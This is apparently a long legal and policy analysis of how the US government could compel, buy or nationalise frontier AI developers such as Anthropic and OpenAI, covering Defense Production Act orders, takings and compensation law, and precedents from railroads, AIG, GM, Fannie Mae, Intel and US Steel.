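The mildest demand is for faster access to a model that the developer already sells. If the developer is short of computing power, it would have to serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers. The government's case is straightforward because the statute authorizes such demands and officials regularly use it this way, including for software and IT services. Rozenshtein calls the authority well established. The liability shield would also prevent customers who got slower service from collecting damages from the developer for obeying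 the order.

The company's best argument against an order is that it doesn't supply an unreleased model, or makes it only for its own use. A developer may use a more capable system internally for months before selling it, and could make this argument during that time. The argument is fairly good under the default rules, though Commerce could try to override it. An order for a product already on sale would almost certainly stand, but it would do little for a national project because the developer could still decide what to train next.

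### The same model without contractual limits

Hegseth was most likely demanding Claude as it was, but without Anthropic's two restrictions. The government would say that this is the same product on different terms, since deleting a contract clause doesn't change the model's weights. Congress also let the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

Anthropic would answer that its restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. It could also point to the regulation, which lets a supplier refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms. Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed that the question was open but thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government.

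Evidence from the two lawsuits has since helped each side. Lin found that the restrictions on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the department used Claude. On those facts, the clause looks quite separate from the product, which helps the government. But the government won in the D.C. Circuit partly because Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude itself. If those built-in restrictions are the real problem, deleting the clause won't solve it, and the Pentagon would need Anthropic to retrain the model.

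### A retrained model

A developer ordered to retrain a model would have to make something new. The government has some support for such an order in the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing a critical technology item, because retraining is a kind of development. Baker notes that agencies including the Department of Homeland Security already believe the government can make companies accept orders for things they don't ordinarily produce.

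Baker disagrees with those agencies. He thinks that if Congress had wanted such a power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law", and it isn't. The regulation also supports his view, since by default it lets companies refuse to supply what they don't make. The major questions doctrine, which three justices applied in the tariff ruling, strengthens the objection. In California, the government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that nobody can update a Claude model like ordinary software. The company has to train a new model to replace the old one, so it is hard to describe retraining as a change to an existing product.

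The FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones are a partial precedent. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because he thought Congress had chosen not to give it that authority. The FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, an old procedural law that does not expressly authorize the government to compel production. The DPA does, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did.

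Forced retraining also raises a First Amendment question that the other demands mostly don't. If a developer's training choices are editorial choices, like a newspaper's decisions about what to print, then an order to remove Claude's objections to autonomous weapons would make Anthropic express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some algorithmic selection of content as protected expression, though several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The government would probably reply that it is buying a tool and that Anthropic remains free to denounce how the military uses it.

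The free-speech argument seems weaker for a model that helps choose targets than for one that writes essays, because the targeting model's refusals look more like a limit on function than an opinion. Lin's ruling protected what Anthropic said about its restrictions, but it doesn't settle whether training a model is itself speech.

Even if the government won in court, it would have trouble enforcing the order. It is much harder for a judge to tell whether reluctant engineers retrained a model as well as they could have than whether a company delivered a thousand masks.

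### Most of a developer's computing capacity

Suppose the president wanted 80% of a developer's chips for several years, to train a model that officials had specified. This would disrupt the business more than retraining would, but the statute fits it better in one respect, because the allocation power explicitly covers "facilities". The Act defines these to include buildings and the services that go with using them, and a data centre that sells computing time easily fits that definition. The government would also argue that advanced chips are scarce and that the allocation power exists to redirect scarce goods to defence.

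The argument works best against cloud companies, which already sell computing to outsiders. If Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, officials could place a rated order with Amazon for the same chips and leave Anthropic without them. A developer that owns its chips has a better defence because it sells access to finished models and keeps its training capacity for itself. It could claim the exception for things a company makes only for its own use. The government would then have to turn to allocation, which presidents have used so rarely that there is little law on its limits.

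The company could also argue that the order takes too much of its capacity. During the Korean War the government divided metals between military and civilian users, and the civilian industries kept operating. An order for 80% of one developer's chips would leave it unable to train competitive models of its own. Such an order begins to resemble a seizure, which the DPA no longer authorises. A judge who followed Justice Jackson's reasoning in the steel case could decide that a president may not use the allocation clause to recover a power that Congress let lapse. The owners would also have a claim for compensation beyond the usual price of the computing time.

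A court would probably let the government reserve a tenth of a company's capacity for six months in a real emergency. An order reserving most of the company's capacity for years seems unlikely to survive in court, at least without a war. There is no obvious point between the two at which an order would exceed the government's power. An administration that wanted to use this power would do better to begin with a small order and extend it.

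### Whether the powers have expired

Title I's compulsory powers, Title III's funding and Title VII's information-gathering powers all expire on a date set by Congress unless Congress renews them. The permanent parts include the liability shield, foreign investment review and the rules for voluntary agreements among companies. If Congress let the temporary powers lapse, a president could still bring developers together to cooperate but could not order them to do anything.

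Congress's last extension before the Anthropic dispute ran to the end of September 2026. It is unclear whether Congress has renewed the powers since then, or for how long. On 22 October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported more funding for a pipeline that would carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. This is weak evidence of a renewal, because the Act lets the government honour earlier commitments after its powers expire. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026) is slightly stronger evidence, because it describes a new plan, also from October, to pay for more fuel refining. The powers are probably still in force, but a developer that received a rated order now would want its lawyers to confirm that first.

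The expiry also gives Congress unusual leverage. When the powers next come up for renewal, the new Democratic majorities can decline to renew them, or pass a renewal that limits what the government may demand of AI companies. Trump would then have to accept those limits or lose the powers. Congress wouldn't need to override a veto, as it would to end an IEEPA emergency. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the rules for military AI, and a renewal bill would be a convenient place to do it. If Congress has already granted a long extension, it won't have this leverage until that extension is due to end.

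### How close an order comes to running a company

The DPA lets the government place orders with a company, but the company's executives still choose its research, hire its staff and decide when to release its models. Officials must know what they want, describe it in an order and wait for delivery. The researchers could also resign, as they could after a seizure.

An administration could get further by combining the powers. It might demand a developer's training plans under Title VII, reserve some of the developer's computing capacity under Title I, and pay for new data centres under Title III on condition that defence work came first. With a willing developer, this could amount to soft nationalisation and would be fairly close to a national project. A developer that resisted could slow every step. Bullock expected that Anthropic would have obeyed a DPA order under protest, because of the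 criminal penalties, and immediately asked a judge to suspend it, which judges can sometimes do within days.

Compliance would be less certain under the DPA than in a national project, where it would be routine. Officials who wanted half of a developer's chips might get them, but only after a legal fight they could lose, and they would have to start again for the next demand.

Threatening an order may be more useful than issuing one. Baker observes that potential authority is sometimes enough to get a result "through consultation without invoking the law". Leading AI companies other than Anthropic had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before Hegseth's deadline, without an order under the Act. Anthropic refused despite the threat, and the government went to another supplier.

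## How could Congress nationalise developers, and what would it have to pay?

Congress could almost certainly pass a law transferring an AI developer to the government. The government would have to pay the owners roughly what the company is worth, which for OpenAI or Anthropic is now more than a trillion dollars. It could not make the researchers stay. No such law is close to passing, but a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which the Cairo Review read as an early sign of contingency planning.

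### What the law would contain

Courts give Congress wide latitude over what counts as a public use, so they are unlikely to strike down a takeover because of its purpose. It would be harder to decide whether to take a company's shares or only its assets. If Congress took the shares, the government would get the whole business, including its contracts, leases, debts and employment agreements. If it took only assets, such as data centres and model weights, it could leave the debts behind but would have to make new agreements with cloud providers and staff.

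Taking shares would work for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI. Google's AI research is part of a company that also runs a search engine and YouTube, and xAI has merged with SpaceX. Congress would have to split those companies first or take the assets of their AI divisions.

The law would also have to name a recipient, such as a department or a new government corporation, and provide money, either through an appropriation or by letting the recipient borrow. It should set a date and a method for valuing the company, but the resulting price wouldn't be final, because the Supreme Court held in *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893) that although Congress decides what to take, judges decide what compensation is just.

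Owners who thought the price too low could sue under the Tucker Act, an 1887 law that allows constitutional claims for money against the United States. The Court of Federal Claims hears these cases without a jury, and owners normally have six years to file. The Treasury pays final judgments from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no fixed limit, so setting aside too little money for the takeover would only delay payment. Congress could try to bar such claims explicitly, but a court might then block the takeover because the owners would have no way to get paid.

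### The railroads, 1917 to 1920

The federal government seized the railroads in the First World War rather than nationalising them, but Congress still worked out terms for an entire industry.

In August 1916, eight months before the United States entered the First World War, Congress added a clause to an army spending bill that let the president, in wartime, take possession of "any system or systems of transportation" to move troops and equipment, or for other purposes connected with the emergency. In a proclamation of 26 December 1917, reprinted in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919), President Wilson used the clause to take control of nearly all the country's railroads, along with their terminals, warehouses and telegraph lines, from noon on 28 December.

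Wilson also explained why voluntary cooperation had failed. A committee of railway executives had been trying to run the lines as one system, but coordinating traffic shifted earnings from some companies to others, and the committee had no power to compensate those that lost out. AI developers would have a similar problem if they pooled their chips for one government training run, because the companies that gave up the most capacity would lose customers to the rest.

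Wilson appointed his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, as director general of railroads. McAdoo's orders overrode everyone else's, but the existing boards, officers and employees kept running trains in their companies' names, and shareholders kept receiving their regular dividends. The government also ordered more than 100,000 new cars and 1,930 locomotives for $380 million.

Congress did not set the owners' terms until 21 March 1918, when it passed the Federal Control Act. The act let the president guarantee each railroad an annual payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. A line that had averaged $10 million a year could get $10 million whether it earned $15 million or $2 million under federal control. The government kept any surplus and covered any shortfall. It also had to return the property in substantially the same condition.

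A company that rejected its compensation offer could take the dispute to three referees, and then to the Court of Claims, which would presume the referees' figure was right unless someone proved otherwise. In the meantime, the president could pay the company up to 90% of the estimated amount. Congress put $500 million into a revolving fund to cover compensation, operating costs and new equipment.

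Estimates of the final cost are hard to reconcile. Financial History (2024), a magazine, puts the total payment to the railroads' owners at just over $1 billion. That looks too low for 26 months of control, because the guarantees alone came to roughly $900 million a year. The figure is closer to the usual estimates of the Treasury's net loss, which subtract what the railroads earned. The government often paid owners more than their lines were making, because wages and fuel costs rose faster than the rates it charged.

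Wilson returned the railroads on 1 March 1920, under the *Transportation Act of 1920*. Congress had described the 1918 act as emergency legislation and limited federal control to 21 months after the proclamation of a ratified peace treaty. But the Senate had not ratified the treaty, so that period hadn't begun. The railroads went back because too few members of Congress wanted to keep them. McAdoo had asked for five more years of federal control and the rail unions had campaigned for permanent public ownership, but Congress agreed to neither.

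The government's way of running the railroads could carry over to AI better than its way of paying for them. Officials could leave a developer's managers in place and direct them from above, as McAdoo did. But compensation based on three years of past earnings would give most AI developers nothing. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in stock, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*.

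The 1918 Congress foresaw a version of this problem. It let the president agree a different sum if "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made past earnings a plainly unfair basis for payment, or if those earnings didn't yet fully reflect recent spending on improvements. Almost every frontier developer would qualify for that exception, so the formula would rarely determine what the government paid.

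### Conrail and the price of bankrupt lines

Half a century later, Congress went further and transferred title to railroad property. Penn Central, the largest railroad in the north-east, had gone bankrupt in 1970, and several smaller lines were also insolvent. In the Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973, Congress created a company, Conrail, to take over the routes worth keeping. The bankrupt companies' creditors would receive payment mainly in Conrail securities.

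The creditors objected that shares in a railroad likely to lose money did not amount to just compensation. In the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* (1974), the Supreme Court let the plan proceed because the creditors could sue the government under the Tucker Act for any shortfall. Congress can therefore pay partly in securities of doubtful value, so long as the Treasury must make up any difference.

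Conrail began operating in April 1976, and lawyers argued about the price for years in a special three-judge court. Government planners valued much of the property at little more than its scrap value, because the lines had been losing money. The creditors wanted far more, arguing that other railroads or public agencies would have bought many of the routes. Penn Central's estate settled for about $2.1 billion, more than four years after the transfer.

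Conrail shows that Congress can buy failed companies cheaply, but that the argument over the price can still be long. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue for nationalisation if there is a similar collapse. But investors have not rejected either company so far, and a government that acted now would be buying near the top of the market.

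### Valuing a company for what it may become

Just compensation usually means fair market value, the price that a willing and informed buyer would pay a willing seller. When the government takes a building, it generally doesn't have to pay for the lost goodwill of the business inside, but the rule is different when it takes over the business itself. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the army had occupied an Omaha laundry for most of the Second World War and kept it running. The Supreme Court held that the owners could claim for the lost value of their customer routes as well as for the use of the machines.

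This matters because most of a frontier developer's value lies in profits it hasn't made yet. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reported that Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. A valuation of $2 trillion is about 45 times that revenue, annualised. A judge can refuse to value property based on a merely speculative use, and government lawyers would argue that much of this price is speculation. But they would struggle to persuade a court that the price wasn't the market value when thousands of investors had just paid it.

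Anthropic has had a public share price since 19 November, which gives a clearer starting point for calculating compensation, but the price isn't stable. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). For a company worth about $2 trillion, a 13% fall is roughly $260 billion, well over a year's spending on a project at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. Congress could change the compensation by that much through its choice of valuation date.

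OpenAI is harder to value because its shares don't trade publicly. Its latest price comes from a funding round in which investors bought about 1% of the company, often on terms that ordinary shareholders don't get. Applying that price to every share may overstate what the whole company would sell for. The owners would reply that buyers normally pay extra for control, and that the government would be taking full control.

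Courts try to exclude any loss of value caused by the planned taking itself, so officials could not simply threaten nationalisation, wait for the price to drop and then buy. Courts would find it harder to decide how to treat losses from earlier government pressure. If the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic had driven away customers two years before a takeover, for example, the owners would say that the ban was part of the takeover effort, and the government would call it an unrelated procurement decision.

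### A trillion-dollar purchase and the debt limit

In late September 2026 OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026). That month Mondaq reported that federal debt had passed $40 trillion, against a legal limit of $41.1 trillion. The Treasury could therefore borrow less than $1.1 trillion more, and borrowing $1.4 trillion to buy OpenAI would have broken the limit by at least $300 billion.

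OpenAI's price has since fallen. The company scaled back the round and raised the first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The table compares the possible purchases with the September debt figures, but the government has kept borrowing since then, so the real gaps are larger.

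| Purchase | Price | Minimum amount over the debt limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, valuation sought in September | $1.4 trillion | $0.3 trillion |
| OpenAI, November funding round | $1.25 trillion | $0.15 trillion |
| Anthropic, first day of trading | about $2 trillion | $0.9 trillion |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, November prices | about $3.25 trillion | $2.15 trillion |

A takeover would be more affordable than these figures suggest. Congress sets the debt limit and could raise it in the law that authorised the takeover. The government could also buy only a controlling share, for roughly half the price, or pay in instalments. Borrowing $1.4 trillion at an assumed 4% interest would cost $56 billion a year, which the government could afford. It would also gain a valuable asset that it could later sell. It sold its Conrail stock for about $1.6 billion in 1987, although by then it had put roughly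 $7 billion into the company.

Paying the owners in Treasury bonds would not get around the debt limit, because those bonds count towards it whether the government sells them or hands them to former shareholders. Most bonds that another body issues with a federal guarantee also count. Bonds without a guarantee would not, but the owners could argue that these bonds were worth less than their face value and sue for the difference, as Penn Central's creditors did.

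The purchase price also leaves out later costs. Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). A government that bought the shares would inherit those contracts. If it bought OpenAI, it would inherit losses of more than $40 billion a year, unless it cut spending or raised prices. The purchase would also pose a political problem, because most of the money would go to existing shareholders before the project had trained anything. Anthropic's seven co-founders would receive nearly $150 billion at the offering price.

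### Taking the shares as a tax

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government acquire shares in the largest AI companies without paying for them. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates the fund's value at $7 trillion. Companies such as Google, whose AI operations are part of a larger business, would have to separate the two.

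A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose its members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block decisions but couldn't force one through if every other shareholder opposed it. In practice other shareholders rarely vote as a bloc, so the commission could probably win most votes. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down and share the profits, but a later Congress that wanted a national project could give the commission different instructions.

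Ilya Somin, a libertarian law professor, argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that Sanders' plan is a taking whatever Congress calls it. If calling it a tax were enough, he says, Congress could take someone's house and call that a tax payable in land. He also argues that shares are private property and that taking half of them is still confiscation. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York required a building's owner to accept a small cable installation on her roof.

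Sanders's defenders could answer that courts hardly ever treat a tax as a taking, however heavy it is. But this tax is designed partly to transfer control, whereas an ordinary tax collects money and lets the owner decide what to sell. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which would be close to impossible for a tax on shares if a court classed it as direct. The bill would probably not survive in court in its present form. It is unlikely to be tested there, however. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave it "virtually no chance" in June, and Trump could veto it if it passed.

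### Model weights as property, and regulation as a taking

Congress could instead leave the shares alone and take only the weights, but it would probably still have to pay. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data about its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data when it considered competitors' products. The court found that this would be a taking only for data submitted while the law promised secrecy.

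*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains why the ruling matters so much to AI developers. A mathematical training process produces the weights, so they lack the human author that copyright requires, and patents cover only some of the methods. Trade secrecy is therefore the main protection for a developer's most valuable property.

Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can volunteer new models for government testing with confidentiality protections. If officials later used one of those models in a national project, the developer could cite the promise of confidentiality in a claim for compensation, much as Monsanto did. A developer that had handed over the same model without such a promise would have a weaker claim.

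Musser's advice to give companies a way to seek compensation would also suit a nationalisation law. A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco ingredients that gave companies no way to seek compensation for their secrets, but in *Monsanto* the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent companies to arbitration first. An arbitration panel, similar to the railroad referees, would make a judge less likely to stop the takeover, and it could start work on the price immediately.

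The government usually owes no compensation for regulation that leaves property with its owner. A rule that destroys all economic value can automatically count as a taking, though one judge in the tobacco case thought this principle applied only to land. Otherwise courts use a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), a case the same bankrupt railroad brought after the city refused to let it build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Judges consider how much the rule reduces the property's value, how far it upsets expectations that investors reasonably relied on, and whether it resembles outright appropriation. The railroad lost, partly because it could go on using the terminal as before.

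Under this test, the government could require safety tests or delay a model's release for several months without owing anything. It would come much closer to a taking if it ordered developers to train only models approved by a federal board and to give most of their capacity to government work. Recent investors would have a weaker case on the second factor. Anyone who bought Anthropic shares in November knew that the Pentagon had threatened the company in February, and could hardly claim to have expected no government interference. But that argument wouldn't help the government if it took the shares themselves.

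Musser notes that the government can sometimes avoid paying for property taken in an emergency. The classic case is destruction, as when officials pull down a house to stop a fire. By that reasoning, the government might owe nothing for deleting a dangerous model. The exception would help much less if the government kept the model and used it, as it would want to do in a national project.

### Whether the staff would stay

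The strongest practical objection to nationalisation is that Congress can buy a company but can't make its researchers stay. The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and courts don't order people to perform employment contracts. Railroad workers mostly stayed under federal control in 1918, but their work was well understood and they had few other employers to go to. AI researchers can often choose among several companies.

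jhallard, the former AI engineer, expects the damage to start before anyone resigns. People would work fewer late nights, communicate more formally and spend more time protecting themselves with paperwork. Then three or four important people might leave within a month, probably beginning with senior safety researchers, and the reorganisations that followed would slow everyone else. He built this sequence as a thought experiment, and it assumes a company that resists. Staff at a developer whose leaders supported the project might behave quite differently.

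Buying out the shareholders could make researchers more likely to leave, because it would turn their vested shares into cash all at once. The price would also reflect the market's expectation that they would stay. If half of them then left, the government would have paid for know-how it never received, and the former shareholders would not have to return the money.

The government could try to keep key researchers with retention pay. Offering 500 of them $20 million a year each would cost $10 billion a year, or less than 1% of OpenAI's September valuation. Congress would have to exempt the new body from federal pay scales, which stop far below that, and defend the salaries to voters. It could also replace unvested stock with cash paid over several years to those who stayed. But jhallard doubts that money would keep the people who matter most, who in his view care more about the mission and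 the work. He notes that Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and, in early 2026, still hadn't caught up with the leading developers.

If the government controlled every frontier developer, researchers would have fewer other places to work, at least within the United States. This would probably keep more of them than pay alone. But buying every developer would cost many times more than buying one, and the government still couldn't make the researchers work hard.

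The other reply is that developers may soon need fewer researchers because they are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard accepts that this could weaken his argument. In his illustration, a company that relies on 200 irreplaceable people is very hard to coerce, while one run by 15 executives with largely automated research is more like an ordinary defence contractor. He thinks the most likely long-run outcome is that the government waits for research to be automated, but he accepts that the last 50 researchers might prove impossible to replace and keep their leverage indefinitely.

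If the government waited until a company had automated its research, it would be more certain of what it was getting. But the company would probably be worth far more than $1.4 trillion by then, and the government would have to pay its owners that higher price.

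## Could the government gain control by buying shares or rescuing a company?

A small shareholding, such as the 5% of OpenAI discussed in 2026, would give the government a valuable asset but very little control. Rescues have given it much more control. In 2008 and 2009, federal officials replaced the heads of failing companies, and a regulator took full control of the management of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. But the powers used in those rescues have since lapsed or don't cover AI companies, and the leading developers can still raise money from private investors.

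### Votes, board seats and vetoes

Shareholders control a company mainly by electing its directors, who hire and fire the chief executive. An owner with more than half the votes can usually replace the whole board, while an owner with 5% needs many other shareholders' support. A board seat gives the government information and one vote among perhaps ten, and that director owes legal duties to the company.

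A contract can give a shareholder more or less power than its shares alone would. A "golden share" is a single share that carries a veto over a list of decisions, even if it has no financial value. Depending on the list, an official could use the veto to stop a developer from releasing a model or moving its headquarters abroad. But a veto can't make the developer start a training run, so a golden share doesn't provide enough control for a national project.

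The five cases below cover most of the range.

| Company | Legal basis | What the government received | Who ran the company | How the government left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 2025 | Grants under the CHIPS Act | About 9.9% of the shares | Its existing managers | It still holds the shares |
| US Steel, 2025 | Foreign investment review | One golden share | Managers under Nippon Steel | It still holds the share |
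| AIG, 2008 | Federal Reserve emergency lending | 79.9% of the equity | A chief executive whom the Treasury secretary picked | It sold its last shares in 2012 |
| General Motors, 2009 | The 2008 bank rescue law | 60.8% of the common stock | New managers under a reshaped board | It sold its last shares in 2013 |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | A 2008 housing law | Management control, and rights to 79.9% of the common stock | Their regulator | It has not left |

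### Intel

Intel had won federal grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. Much of the money was still unpaid in August 2025, when President Trump asked for a tenth of the company. Under the agreement described in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice filed with the securities regulator, the government would pay $8.87 billion for up to 433.3 million new shares, at below the market price. The administration didn't need a new appropriation, because about $5.7 billion was grant money Intel was already due to receive and the other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

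The government's stake in Intel carries no board seat, as SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025) reported. The Commerce Department must also vote for the board's nominees and proposals, though it can vote freely on some matters, including any proposal that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. That exception could be useful in a dispute, but with 9.9% of the shares, the government would still need other shareholders to vote with it.

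The government has more influence over whether Intel keeps its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's share of that business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each. The government's existing stake was worth roughly $41 billion in October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, which implies a price of about $95 a share. At that price, selling the foundry business would let the government buy shares for about $18 billion less than they were worth, at the other shareholders' expense. This is a strong deterrent, though Intel could still sell.

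The government also made a concession by agreeing to treat most of Intel's obligations under its main grant agreement as discharged. Unlike a passive shareholding, a grant can require a company to build a particular factory by a particular date.

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department had the authority to make this deal. The CHIPS Act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees to build factories, and doesn't mention buying a company's stock. In the department's favour, the act also lets the secretary make agreements on terms he considers appropriate, and Intel consented. Intel warned investors that a court or Congress might find the transaction "unauthorized, void or voidable". Few people could challenge the deal in court, since taxpayers generally can't sue over how the government spends money.

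Trump regards the Intel deal as a triumph. On 5 June 2026 he said it had made the country about $50 billion, and by late September he was saying about $60 billion. At the October valuation, the paper gain was about $32 billion. The deal is hard to copy with AI developers because Intel was waiting for federal grants that Congress had already funded, and the developers aren't waiting for anything similar.

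### The US Steel golden share

The government paid nothing for its golden share in US Steel. In January 2025, President Biden blocked Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, from buying US Steel for nearly $15 billion, on national security grounds. President Trump ordered a new review and allowed the sale that June, on the condition that the companies sign a security agreement. His authority came from the foreign investment provisions of the Defense Production Act.

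The share pays no dividend. It lets the government appoint one director and veto a cut in the promised investment, a move of the headquarters from Pittsburgh, a transfer of production or jobs abroad, and some plant closures. While Trump is president, US Steel's charter gives the vetoes to him or someone he designates. After that, they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

The administration used this power within three months. US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told the company's chief executive that Trump would block the plan, and the company dropped it. The government's share in US Steel has no financial value, but it had more effect on how the company was run than the government's Intel stake, worth tens of billions of dollars, has visibly had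 at Intel.

A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the company's sale, transfers of model weights abroad, and the release of models that fail a safety test. Getting a developer to issue one would be difficult. Trump could demand a golden share in US Steel because Nippon needed his permission to buy the company. American investors don't need that permission to buy shares in Anthropic. A foreign fund sometimes does, but officials could more easily limit the fund's own rights than use its small purchase to demand vetoes over the whole company.

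### AIG

American International Group, or AIG, was an insurer that had promised to cover banks' losses on mortgage securities. By September 2008 it couldn't meet its obligations, and the Federal Reserve feared that its failure would bring down other firms. The Fed agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which allowed emergency loans in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In return AIG had to give up a 79.9% equity stake, which three trustees held in a trust for the Treasury's benefit.

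Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson insisted that AIG get a new chief executive and picked Edward Liddy, a retired insurance executive. But AIG's contracts remained enforceable. In March 2009 the company paid about $165 million in bonuses to staff in the division that had caused most of its losses. The administration objected publicly but concluded that it could not lawfully stop the payments. If the government became the majority owner of an AI developer, the developer's commitments to cloud companies and employees would likewise remain in place.

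The government eventually committed a total of about $182 billion. It sold its last shares in December 2012, and the Treasury and the Fed reported a combined gain of $22.7 billion.

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder run by the insurer's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued over the terms. In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Fed had authority to lend but not to demand equity in exchange. He awarded no damages, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would probably have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out his ruling on the equity, finding that any such claim belonged to AIG, whose board had already declined to sue. So no binding decision settles whether the Fed could take the shares.

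The Fed can't repeat the AIG loan. In 2010 Congress amended section 13(3) to require that emergency lending go through a programme that is open to many borrowers and approved by the Treasury secretary, which rules out a programme designed to save one company.

### General Motors

General Motors (GM) was running out of cash in late 2008. The House passed a rescue bill for the car industry in December, but the Senate blocked it. President Bush then turned to the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund that Congress had created in October to buy assets from "financial institutions". GM partly owned a lender, but a carmaker is not normally considered a financial institution. Pension funds objected to the use of TARP in Chrysler's similar rescue, but an appeals court held that they had no standing to raise the issue. The Supreme Court later vacated that judgment. In effect, the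 administration was able to use TARP for carmakers because nobody could bring the right lawsuit in time.

The Obama administration took a much more active part. In March 2009 it rejected GM's restructuring plan and told its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, to resign. GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June, and within six weeks a new company financed mainly by the Treasury had bought the parts worth keeping. The Treasury held 60.8% of the new company's common stock. The rest went to the Canadian and Ontario governments, a union health trust and the old company's creditors.

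The US government had the votes to run GM but chose not to. Although the Treasury picked a new chairman, Edward Whitacre, it promised to stay out of daily management and vote only on major matters such as the choice of directors, and it largely kept that promise. In November 2009 GM's board abandoned the sale of Opel, its European business, which embarrassed the German government while Chancellor Angela Merkel was visiting Washington. The White House said it had played no part in the decision.

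The Treasury sold its last General Motors shares in December 2013, losing about $11 billion of the roughly $50 billion it had invested. Its authority to make new investments under the Troubled Asset Relief Program had ended in 2010.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, and in 2008 they owned or guaranteed about half of American mortgages. That July, as their losses grew, Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency. In certain circumstances, the act let the agency appoint itself conservator of either company, meaning it would take charge of the company to preserve it rather than wind it up. The agency took over both companies on 6 September.

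The agency replaced both chief executives. It also acquired all the powers of the companies' directors, officers and shareholders, so it could direct their business without winning a vote. The Treasury provided the money in exchange for senior preferred stock and warrants for 79.9% of each company's common stock. In 2012 the agency and the Treasury changed the terms so that nearly all future profits went to the Treasury.

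Shareholders challenged that change in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). The Supreme Court rejected their claim that the agency had exceeded its statutory powers, because the 2008 act lets a conservator act in the interests of the agency and the public even when this isn't best for the company. It also held that the president can dismiss the agency's director at will, which gives the president considerable influence over the two companies.

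This comes closest to the control that a national project would require, and the government still has that control 18 years later. When asked in June 2026 about selling shares to the public, Trump said, "We're thinking about an IPO for that", and added that there was no rush.

Congress could pass a similar law for AI developers, giving a regulator the power to take over any developer that was failing or had lost control of a dangerous model. But the Treasury would be more exposed to compensation claims than it was with Fannie and Freddie. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected claims that the 2012 profit arrangement was a taking, partly because the two companies had long operated under a regulator that could take control of them. AI developers have no such history. Investors who bought shares after the law passed would have a weaker claim than those who already owned them.

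### The 2026 proposals

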